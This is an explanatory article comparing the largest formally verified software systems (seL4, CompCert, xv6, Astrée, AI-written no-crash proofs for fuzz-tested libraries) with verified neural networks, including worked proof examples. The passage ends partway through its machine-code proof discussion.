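# How the largest formally verified neural networks compare in scale with the largest verified software systems

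## What does it mean to prove something about a program or a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property on every input it may receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Researchers have applied it to ordinary software for decades, and the best-known results are the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert. Since about 2017, a second field has developed to verify neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. Researchers in both fields report verifying ever larger systems, but they prove different things by different methods, so comparing the scale of their results has to start with what a proof establishes in each field.

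### Programs

The function below, in the programming language C, checks whether the first n numbers in a list are all different. It compares each number with every later one.

```c
bool all_different(int a[], int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++) {
            if (a[i] == a[j]) {
                return false;
            }
        }
    }
    return true;
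}
```

A proof about this function needs a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do. *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, a tutorial for the programming language and proof tool Lean, describes a common form of specification with two parts. The precondition is what the caller must ensure, and the postcondition is what the program must then ensure. Here the precondition is that the list holds at least n numbers. The postcondition is that the function returns true exactly when no two of the first n positions hold the same number.

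Functional correctness means that a program does exactly what its specification says on every allowed input. For seL4, this means that the specification allows everything the C code can do, as Klein puts it in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The no-crash property is weaker and requires only that a program never crashes or makes a memory error. If the third line of the function had `j <= n`, the function could read one place past the end of the list and would lose both properties. If the fourth line had `>` in place of `==`, the function would still never crash, but it would not be functionally correct because it would test whether the list is in ascending order.

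Tests can miss such faults even when they run every line. The paper *seL4* gives a one-line fragment of C that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 together run both branches without error. But x = 0, y = −1 causes a division by zero, and so does x = −1, y = 0.

For the ten-line function, the no-crash property is easy to prove because i and j are always between 0 and n − 1 when the function reads the list. Proving functional correctness is harder because it requires finding a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass through the loop and that every pass preserves. For the outer loop, one such invariant is "every number before position i differs from all the numbers that follow it". This holds trivially before the first pass, when there are no numbers before position i. Each pass then compares the number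 at position i with everything after it. If it finds a match, false is the right answer. If it finds none, the statement also holds for i + 1. Once i reaches n, the statement covers the whole list, and true is the right answer.

People write proofs like this one in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks them mechanically. The Lean tutorial proves that a function with the same task as the one above is correct, though this function keeps a set of the numbers seen so far. The person supplies the invariant (the set contains every number from the earlier passes, and there was no repeat among them), and Lean's automation finds the remaining steps. Lean then translates the finished proof into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. *What is the kernel?* explains that this separation lets users work with elaborate tools for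 building proofs without relying on those tools being free of bugs. If the automation produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it. Large programs require such checking. Klein reports that the proof of seL4 was too long and too technical for anyone to check by hand with confidence. A common measure of proof length is the proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof script divided by the number of lines of verified code.

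The kernel cannot check whether the specification is the right one. According to Lean's reference manual, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. For example, De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a version of the compression library zlib that a general-purpose AI converted to Lean and then proved correct. The theorem, which fits in three lines, is that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes and for every compression level. That is a strong guarantee against losing data, but it sets no limit on the size of the compressed file, so a pair of functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy the theorem.

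The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the checker and the specification. For the version of seL4 that Klein describes, it also includes the C compiler and linker, the hardware, the assembly code, the boot code and the correct use of certain instructions that manage the processor's caches.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer computes f(Ax + b), in the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), where x is the list of inputs, A a table of weights, b a list of constants called biases, and f an activation function. Each neuron in a layer computes one weighted sum, adds its bias and usually applies the activation function. The most common activation function in verification work is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves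 positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each weight or bias that training sets is one parameter.

Some networks do have a specification in the programmer's sense. Bollig gives an example with three ReLU neurons that returns exactly the larger of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Bollig also gives a network of the same shape with less tidy weights, which returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Trained networks look like the second one. A proof of functional correctness would fail for it because it only approximates the maximum.

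Proving that an image classifier recognises dogs would require a mathematical specification of which pixel arrays show a dog, and no such specification exists. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Researchers have therefore turned to properties they can state without it, mainly local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance ε of a given input. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the precondition might be that each of the 784 pixel values differs from the original by at most ε, and the postcondition is that the output for the original class remains the largest.

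Local robustness does not imply that the answer is right, since a network that labels every image "dog" is robust everywhere. Certified accuracy partly addresses this by measuring the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a proof of local robustness at a stated ε. Whole-domain properties hold for every input in the network's operating range, not just those near chosen examples. They are easier to write down when the inputs are physical quantities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) cites a requirement on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions: if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice must not be "clear of conflict".

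A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property automatically. It works on one instance at a time, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network, a property and a time limit. One classifier with a hundred test images therefore yields a hundred instances, and a proof for one image establishes nothing about the others.

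### A network worked by hand

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer use the following network in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. Its nine parameters are six weights and three biases.

```
h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y  = −h₁ + h₂ − 1
```

Let x₁ range from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2. This region contains infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can cover them all at once by computing, for each neuron, an interval containing every value it can take. In h₁, the term −0.5x₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the term 0.5x₂ between −1 and 1. With the bias of 1, the sum lies between −0.5 and 2.5. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.5. Similarly, the sum in h₂ lies between −4 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The output y is smallest when h₁ is large and h₂ is small, and largest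 when h₁ is small and h₂ is large, which gives bounds of −2.5 + 0 − 1 = −3.5 and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

These bounds prove that y ≤ 1 for every input in the region, but they are too loose to settle whether y ≤ 0. The upper bound of 1 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2. No single input produces both, because h₂ reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, where h₁ = 1.5 and y = −0.5. Interval arithmetic allows the combination because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same inputs.

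Both neurons are unstable, meaning that each can be on (with a positive sum) or off (with a sum of zero or less) within the region. Branch and bound handles the two cases of an unstable neuron separately. As *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, ReLU is a straight line in each case, so that neuron no longer needs an approximation.

If h₂ is off, then y = −h₁ − 1, and since h₁ is never negative, y ≤ −1. If h₂ is on, then x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. Because x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive, so the sum inside h₁ is at least −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5. This means h₁ is on as well, without a second split. Interval arithmetic still gives only y ≤ −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, which doesn't prove y ≤ 0. But with both neurons on, the network is one linear formula, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, whose largest value in the region is 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5. So y ≤ 0 in both cases,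 which completes the proof.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks, because every unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and thirty can produce more than a billion. Duong and colleagues note that the problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take exponential time on the hardest instances. Much of the progress in the field has come from tighter bounds that make splits unnecessary. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU between two straight lines and keeps the dependence on the inputs. For h₂, with z as the sum inside it, the upper line runs from (−4, 0) to (2, 2), so h₂ ≤ (z + 4)/3. For h₁, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the verifier can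 use any of these slopes. At a slope of 2/3, the terms in x₂ cancel and leave y ≤ (2/3)x₁ − 2/3, which is never above 0. That proves the property without a split. Since 0 is the lowest upper bound the method can reach here, proving y ≤ −0.25, which is also true, would still require a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

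### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that when a method that over-approximates the network fails to find a proof, the property may be true or false. Adding branch and bound restores completeness, but a verifier with a time limit can still return any of the three answers that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists for local robustness: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. In the worked network, a verifier can refute y ≤ −1 by producing the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, and anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once.

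A statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof because it comes from sampling and holds except with a stated small probability. For example, if more than one input in a thousand in a region violated a property, the chance of drawing 3,000 random inputs from that region and finding no violation would be below 5 percent. Such testing takes little computation even for very large networks. However, it does not rule out rare violations, and an attacker can search for them instead of drawing inputs at random.

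Proofs about networks also have a trusted base, which includes the verifier unless a separate program checks its result. It usually includes an assumption about arithmetic as well, because most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the real-number version.

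Interval reasoning is a form of abstract interpretation, a 1977 framework for analysing programs that replaces the exact set of values a computation can produce with a simpler set that contains it. The same reasoning shows that i in the C function stays between 0 and n − 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) applies zonotopes, a kind of set more precise than intervals, to networks. Earlier work used zonotopes to track rounding errors in programs.

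Although the two examples share a method, they have no common unit of size. The C function has ten lines and no parameters, while the network has nine parameters and takes three lines to write down. Lines of code don't measure a network's size, because a short program with a loop over the layers could run a network with a billion parameters. The proofs also differ, since a person found the invariant that proves the function fully correct, whereas a mechanical search can settle the network's single inequality. Any comparison of the largest verified systems of each kind has to account for both differences.

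## How large are the largest programs proved to do exactly what their specification says?

The largest programs with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness have between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with tens of millions for Linux. Most are kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, because an error in one of these can undermine all the software that relies on it. The proofs are usually many times longer than the programs, and a long proof does not necessarily mean a large program.

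### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel kept very small by moving everything else, including device drivers, into ordinary programs. A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the machine from its mistakes. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of ARM assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the boot code. It took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each line of C it covered. The team found 144 bugs in the C code during verification, after testing and student projects had found 16.

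The proof works by refinement, which means showing that each description of the kernel allows everything the next, more detailed one can do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does from a user's point of view. The executable specification, which a tool generates from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than the kernel itself.

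For example, an abstract specification might require only that the scheduler pick a thread that is ready to run. The executable specification would determine which one, and the C code would have to find it in memory. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another that the C code refines the executable specification. Together, the proofs show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

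In 2009 this argument still assumed that the compiler translates C correctly. By 2013 the researchers had a tool that automatically proves that the compiled machine code refines the C code. It uses SMT solvers (automatic provers for logical formulas) for many steps, so the result is not strictly a single Isabelle theorem. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proof also no longer depends on whether its model of C agrees with the official C standard, because the tool checks the machine code against that model.

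Functional correctness does not show that the specification describes a secure kernel. The team therefore proved security theorems about the abstract specification:

- Integrity means that an application cannot change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation.
- Availability means that it cannot take resources away from others without authorisation.

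Proving these theorems for the specification was much easier than proving them for the code would have been, and refinement extends the results to the code. The theorems have conditions. For example, the integrity theorem does not protect a component from another component that the system designer has allowed to write to it.

seL4's proof has grown far more than the kernel. In 2014 there were 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof. The verified code has grown only from 7,500 to about 10,000 lines. Much of the added proof therefore strengthens the guarantee or extends it to other processors. The proofs now cover versions for Arm, RISC-V and Intel chips, although some versions lack some of the theorems. There are now about 130 lines of proof per line of code, but they prove more than functional correctness.

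The proofs still assume correct boot code, cache handling and hardware. They also do not model time, so the confidentiality theorem does not rule out leaks through how long an operation takes. Versions that run on several processor cores remain unverified. The seL4 project reports that since 2009 it has found no functional-correctness defects in the verified code, but has found defects in unverified versions of the kernel and small ones in every kind of code that the verified versions leave unproved. The developers are reporting on their own work, but this record is consistent with a sound proof whose assumptions are the weak point.

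### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can turn a correct program into a faulty one. CompCert is a C compiler written and proved correct in Rocq. A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs in one possible run of a program. CompCert's main theorem, called semantic preservation, is that every trace of the compiled program is one that the source program allows, provided that the source program does nothing the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

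Compilers work in passes, each of which rewrites the program in a form closer to machine code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that CompCert's proof has a lemma for each pass, showing that the pass preserves traces. The resulting theorem covers every program in a realistic subset of C. It does not establish that those programs are correct. If the programmer of the earlier list-checking function wrote `>` in place of `==`, CompCert would carry the mistake into the machine code.

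*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert's 2005 development at 42,000 lines of Rocq. The Dafny project, which develops a language for verified programming, reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. If both figures describe the same version, the compiler has a little under 5,000 lines. That ratio is far below seL4's 27. One likely reason is that CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Rocq's own functional language and could reason about it directly, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code that changes memory through pointers.

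Researchers independently tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results of different compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports bugs in the middle end (the passes between reading the source code and producing machine code) of every compiler tested except CompCert. In early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was also the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, in which a compiler silently produces a program that computes the wrong result. Random testing cannot prove that no errors remain, but the same test found them in every other compiler, which is good evidence that CompCert's proof prevents real errors.

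Unverified compilers can be much larger. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks. The compiler is about twenty times as long as the estimate for CompCert and can compile Linux, but nobody had proved it correct when the essay appeared in February 2026. In the same month, an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one pass of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, in about four days.

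### Other kernels, compilers and libraries

seL4's proof covers a single processor core. CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, extended functional correctness to several cores running at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe its theorem as contextual refinement: any user program behaves the same on the real kernel as it would on the abstract specification. The proof does not model direct memory access, through which devices such as disks write to memory without involving the processor.

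CakeML is a verified compiler for the language ML. Its developers connected the compiler's proof to a verified processor, so their theorem describes the processor's inputs and outputs as it runs a program's machine code. IronFleet extended the approach to distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network.

HACL* and EverCrypt are libraries of cryptographic functions. These functions are well suited to full specification because a published standard usually defines exactly what each one must compute. A 2026 presentation by the Lean project describes similar work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Engineers rewrote it in Rust, and a tool translates the Rust code into Lean for the proofs.

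### Amazon's isolation engine

A hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. Amazon's cloud service relies on one to keep its customers' data apart. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that runs beneath Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor and controls all access to the virtual machines' memory. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (December 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in 2026.

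Each verified operation is proved totally correct, which means that it always finishes and leaves the system in a state that the specification allows. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a virtual processor that sends a request to turn itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the engine has to return the error code `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged. An engine that returned the right code but also altered another customer's memory could not be proved correct. Separate theorems establish confidentiality and integrity.

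Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified for all operations, but later descriptions are narrower. According to Chong and colleagues, the proofs covered power management, the core requests for managing virtual machines, and part of the handling of memory faults and interrupts. The proofs did not yet cover PCI devices, such as network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon Science compares the project's scale with seL4's. The comparison is fair for seL4's proof in its first years, but that proof is now about four times as long as Amazon's.

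### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Its developers did not design it for verification, whereas most verified kernels were built or rebuilt with a proof in mind. The version that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of them, including a model of the processor and a listing of the kernel's bytes, and AI agents wrote the rest. About 725,000 lines concern the kernel itself, or 109 for every line of its code.

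This ratio is about four times that of seL4 in 2009, partly because the proof goes into more detail. It covers the compiled kernel running on an eight-core RISC-V computer, where interrupts can arrive at any moment and the power can fail. It also covers the assembly and boot code that seL4's proof leaves out, and it does not assume that the compiler is correct. The agents also wrote out many steps in full because this made the proof faster to check. When an agent later translated the whole development into Lean, the result was only about half as long, so proof length is a poor measure of how much someone has proved.

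The main theorem describes what may appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of several permitted errors. The theorem also covers a few other commands and combinations of them, including commands that save files and read them after a restart. For any other command, it guarantees only that the kernel's data structures stay consistent.

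The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze on startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore also point to running the system as a check that it produces output. The seL4 proof, by contrast, shows that the kernel's operations terminate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have no counterpart to seL4's confidentiality theorem, so one process in their system might still be able to obtain information from another.

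Writing exact specifications uncovered a bug that a proof that the kernel never crashes would have missed. When a program asked the kernel to end process number 0, which does not exist, the kernel marked an unused entry in its process table and then killed whichever new process later received that entry. The bug never crashed the kernel or violated its internal safety conditions, but the researchers noticed it because it made the specification of the request so strange.

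*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) also describes a proof that starts from machine code, for the x86 processors in most personal computers and servers. The proof covers a Linux process running one compiled program from beginning to end.

### Which system is the largest?

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on a longer verified program. Solvers, which search for answers to logical problems, can produce certificates that a separate program checks. AI agents wrote three such checkers in Rust and verified them with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. The largest, for SMT solvers, has 45,908 lines, and the three total 87,245.

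| System and version | Verified program | Proof | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | C compiler, just under 5,000 lines (estimate) | 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler | Whether the source program is right |
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | Assembly, boot code, compiler, hardware |
| seL4, current | About 10,000 lines | 1.3 million lines, including security theorems | Boot code, caches, timing, use of several cores |
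| Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 | Core operations of a small Rust program | 330,000 lines of Isabelle | Rust compiler, hardware, PCI devices |
| xv6, October 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Guarantee of progress, leaks between processes |
| SMT certificate checker, 2026 | 45,908 lines of Rust, including proof text | In the same files | Parsers, compiler, Verus's own front end |

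The SMT checker has the most source code in the table, but its line count is not directly comparable with that of seL4. Its 45,908 lines include specifications and proofs, which Verus programmers write in the same files as the code that runs. The essential requirement for a checker, that it never accept a wrong certificate, is also narrower than functional correctness, since a checker that rejected every certificate would meet it. Verification can also miss faults, as when Verus accepted one of the project's checkers even though the step that prints its answer could print the wrong one.

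Excluding proof text, seL4 is still the largest single program in the table with a proof covering its full behaviour, at about 10,000 lines. A library can reach a higher total more easily because each cryptographic function can have its own specification and proof, and adding one need not make the others harder to prove. A library's total can also include code proved to have different properties. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software written and verified by AI agents, but only selected functions have a proof of functional correctness. For the rest, the proof rules out only run-time errors.

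Ranking the programs by proof length gives yet another order. xv6 has the longest proof in the table, but *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on a project that produced more than a hundred times as much proof for 123 libraries. Those proofs cover security properties of the compiled code, which are narrower than functional correctness. The ranking may also change soon. *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (TWiT, 2026) describes AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system that generates proofs that compiled code, including cryptographic code, meets its specification.

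### Why designers keep verified kernels small

Designers of secure systems tried to shrink kernels long before anyone could verify one, because a single bug in privileged code can damage anything on the machine. A small kernel is also easier to prove correct, and much larger software running on top of it can rely on the properties proved. Amazon followed this reasoning when it separated the isolation engine from the Nitro Hypervisor, which also contains device drivers and business logic. In *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) reorganised KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so that its security depends on a small core and they had to verify only that core. An earlier project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor but did not complete the proofs.

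The difficulty of verifying a program depends on how closely its parts are connected as well as on its length. Klein and colleagues note that the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, because its designers have already removed everything that could stand alone. Each function may rely on conditions that all the others must preserve, so a change in one place can break proofs elsewhere. AI agents still face this problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their work because each change affected many files. Their agents also got stuck on the file system while reasoning about individual disk blocks, and finished only after the researchers made them describe the system in terms of files and directories.

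Some designers restrict the kernel so that automatic tools can prove more of it correct. Hyperkernel, for example, limits each operation to a finite amount of work and allows no interrupts while the kernel handles a request. Its developers did not have to write the proof by hand, but their method does not support several cores working at once.

A small verified kernel can still help secure a large system. In a US military research programme, engineers used seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter and ran unverified Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. Klein and colleagues report that a team of attackers with full control of the Linux virtual machine could not break out and affect the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles.

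## How much more code can be covered when the proof only rules out crashes?

Proofs that only rule out crashes cover much larger programs than proofs of functional correctness. In 2003 an automatic tool proved that a 132,000-line Airbus flight-control program has no run-time errors. That program is about thirteen times as long as the verified part of seL4. In 2026 an AI model proved a similar property for test programs built from 123 open-source libraries.

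One reason for the difference is that the no-crash property needs very little specification. Someone had to write down what every seL4 operation should do, but dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array is an error in any C program. A tool can therefore look for such errors without a description of what the program should do.

### Flight-control software

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris, is designed to prove that the kind of C programs these computers run have no run-time errors. The paper *AstréeA*, about a later version of the tool, counts arithmetic overflows, memory overflows and failed assertions among these errors. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code for the program to check as it runs.

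In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The proof was completely automatic and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, using 300 megabytes of memory.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, the method behind the interval calculation for the small network, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose that x is between 0 and 10 in this fragment:

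```c
y = x;
d = x - y + 1;
z = 100 / d;
```

The division is safe because d is always 1. But interval arithmetic treats x and y as independent, which puts x − y between −10 and 10, and d between −9 and 11. That interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot occur. An analyser that also records that y equals x would find that d is 1 and give no warning.

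The analyser cannot tell a false alarm from a real error, so even one false alarm leaves the proof incomplete and an engineer has to examine the code. Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Airbus has to reduce the small number of false alarms Astrée first produces to zero. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) report in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that the tool produced proofs for large control programs without any false alarms, in a few hours of computation.

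Astrée reaches this precision by specialising. According to Delmas and Souyris, its designers first build it for one class of properties and one family of programs, and its users then tune it for each program. The family is control software that repeats its calculations at fixed times, much of it generated automatically. There is no reason to expect so few alarms on programs outside that family.

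Flight-control programs grew quickly, from 130,000 and 250,000 lines for two versions of the A340's program to a million for the A380's, according to slides by Cousot (2007). ENS extended Astrée to the A380's software in 2004, and Airbus began using the tool on it at the end of that year. However, Cousot's figures are program sizes, which don't show that Astrée analyzed the programs without raising alarms.

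The distinction between analysing a program and proving it free of run-time errors matters even more for AstréeA, which analyses software that runs several tasks at once. The French research agency's project page, ANR's *INS*, describes an Airbus program of this kind with 1.6 million lines. After four years of work, the prototype could analyse all of it, "albeit with many alarms", so the result was not a proof. Miné and Delmas describe AstréeA as giving few false positives on a variety of case studies, but a proof requires none.

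Even when the analysis raises no alarms, it proves far less than seL4's proof does. A flight-control program could be free of run-time errors and still move the rudder left whenever the pilot asked for right.

### The software verification competition

Many other automatic tools compete each year in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), the software counterpart of the competition for neural networks. The 2026 edition, which Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. Another 1,731 tasks used Java. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer, so the organisers can detect wrong answers.

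The C tasks use six properties:

- The program never calls a particular function.
- It uses memory safely, so that every pointer it follows and every block it frees is valid, and it never loses track of a block.
- It frees all its memory before it ends.
- Its calculations with signed integers never overflow.
- It has no data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it.
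- It always terminates.

Most of these properties are the same for every program. The first is more flexible because a test program can call the function whenever a chosen condition fails. For the earlier list-checking function, a test program could choose any list and any two different positions in it, then call `error()` if `all_different` returned true even though the numbers at those positions were equal. A proof that the program never calls `error()` would establish half of the function's specification, that it never wrongly returns true. A function that always returned false would still pass. An automatic verifier can therefore prove part of functional correctness, but someone has to specify that part first.

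The programs range from textbook loops of a few dozen lines to Linux device drivers with thousands of lines. Other tasks come from BusyBox and coreutils, two collections of basic Unix commands, and from a library that Amazon's cloud software uses. The number of tasks is a poor guide to the amount of code, since one program can appear in many tasks. For example, 836 tasks concern Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from the rest of a computer, up from 146 the year before.

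A verifier can also produce a witness, a file that supports its answer. The witness may contain loop invariants if the property holds, or describe a run that leads to the error if it fails. The 2026 competition sent 229,118 witnesses for C programs to separate validation tools.

Beyer and Strejček also mention that C and Java lack a clear formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each program does. Tools that analyse C therefore have to rely on their own interpretation of the language. Starting from the compiled program avoids this problem because a processor's instructions are easier to define precisely.

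### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project that proves properties of compiled programs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on the project, and Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs. The project's 123 libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

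A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to a library. A simplified one for cJSON, a C library that reads and writes the common data format JSON, could look like this:

```c
int fuzz_test(const char *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength(data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

The test's author expects only that cJSON will survive any input, including invalid JSON, and provides no list of correct results. This expectation is nearly a specification, and the project made it exact. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem applies to the test program after compilation for a RISC-V processor. For every input below 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

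The number of these inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try them all. Claude had to write a Rocq proof that covers every one, and Rocq's kernel checked it. According to Anthropic, the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library.

Some of the theorems were false at first because the library had a bug. The list-checking function shows how attempting a proof can reveal one. To prove that reading `a[j]` is safe, the prover must show that j is less than n. It can't, because the faulty loop condition `j <= n` allows j = n. That case also shows how to trigger the bug, which takes only a list with a single number. Correcting the condition makes the missing step provable, and the proof can continue.

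Claude did the same with the libraries, patching the bugs it found and then resuming the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. These libraries had already been fuzzed extensively, so the finds are good evidence that the proofs can catch bugs that testing misses.

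What each theorem guarantees depends on its fuzz test. If the test only calls the library, the theorem only rules out crashes. But some fuzz tests also check the library's results, for instance by asserting that decompressing compressed data returns the original. For those tests, the proof also shows that the assertions always hold.

### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

The proofs for all 239 entry points total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the same project, so the published totals may count different sets of proofs.

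The cJSON target has 391 lines of C and its proof has about 630,000 lines, a proof-to-code ratio of about 1,600. The ratio for seL4 in 2009 was 27, even though seL4's theorem is much stronger. Most of the difference arises because the cJSON proof covers machine code, while the ratio counts only lines of C.

A compiler turns one line of C into several instructions. For the comparison `a[i] == a[j]` in the list-checking function, a RISC-V compiler might produce these seven:

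```
slli t0, a2, 2       # 4 times i, as each number takes 4 bytes
add  t0, a0, t0      # address of a[i]
lw   t0, 0(t0)       # load a[i]
slli t1, a3, 2       # 4 times j
add  t1, a0, t1      # address of a[j]
lw   t1, 0(t1)       # load a[j]
beq  t0, t1, found   # jump if they are equal
```

A proof about the C code only has to show that i and j are valid positions in the list. A proof about the machine code also has to track which register holds which value after each instruction. It must show that the address calculations do not overflow, that both addresses lie inside the list, and that nothing has overwritten the registers or the stored list in the meantime. C keeps values separate in variables and arrays, but the processor has only registers and one large memory.

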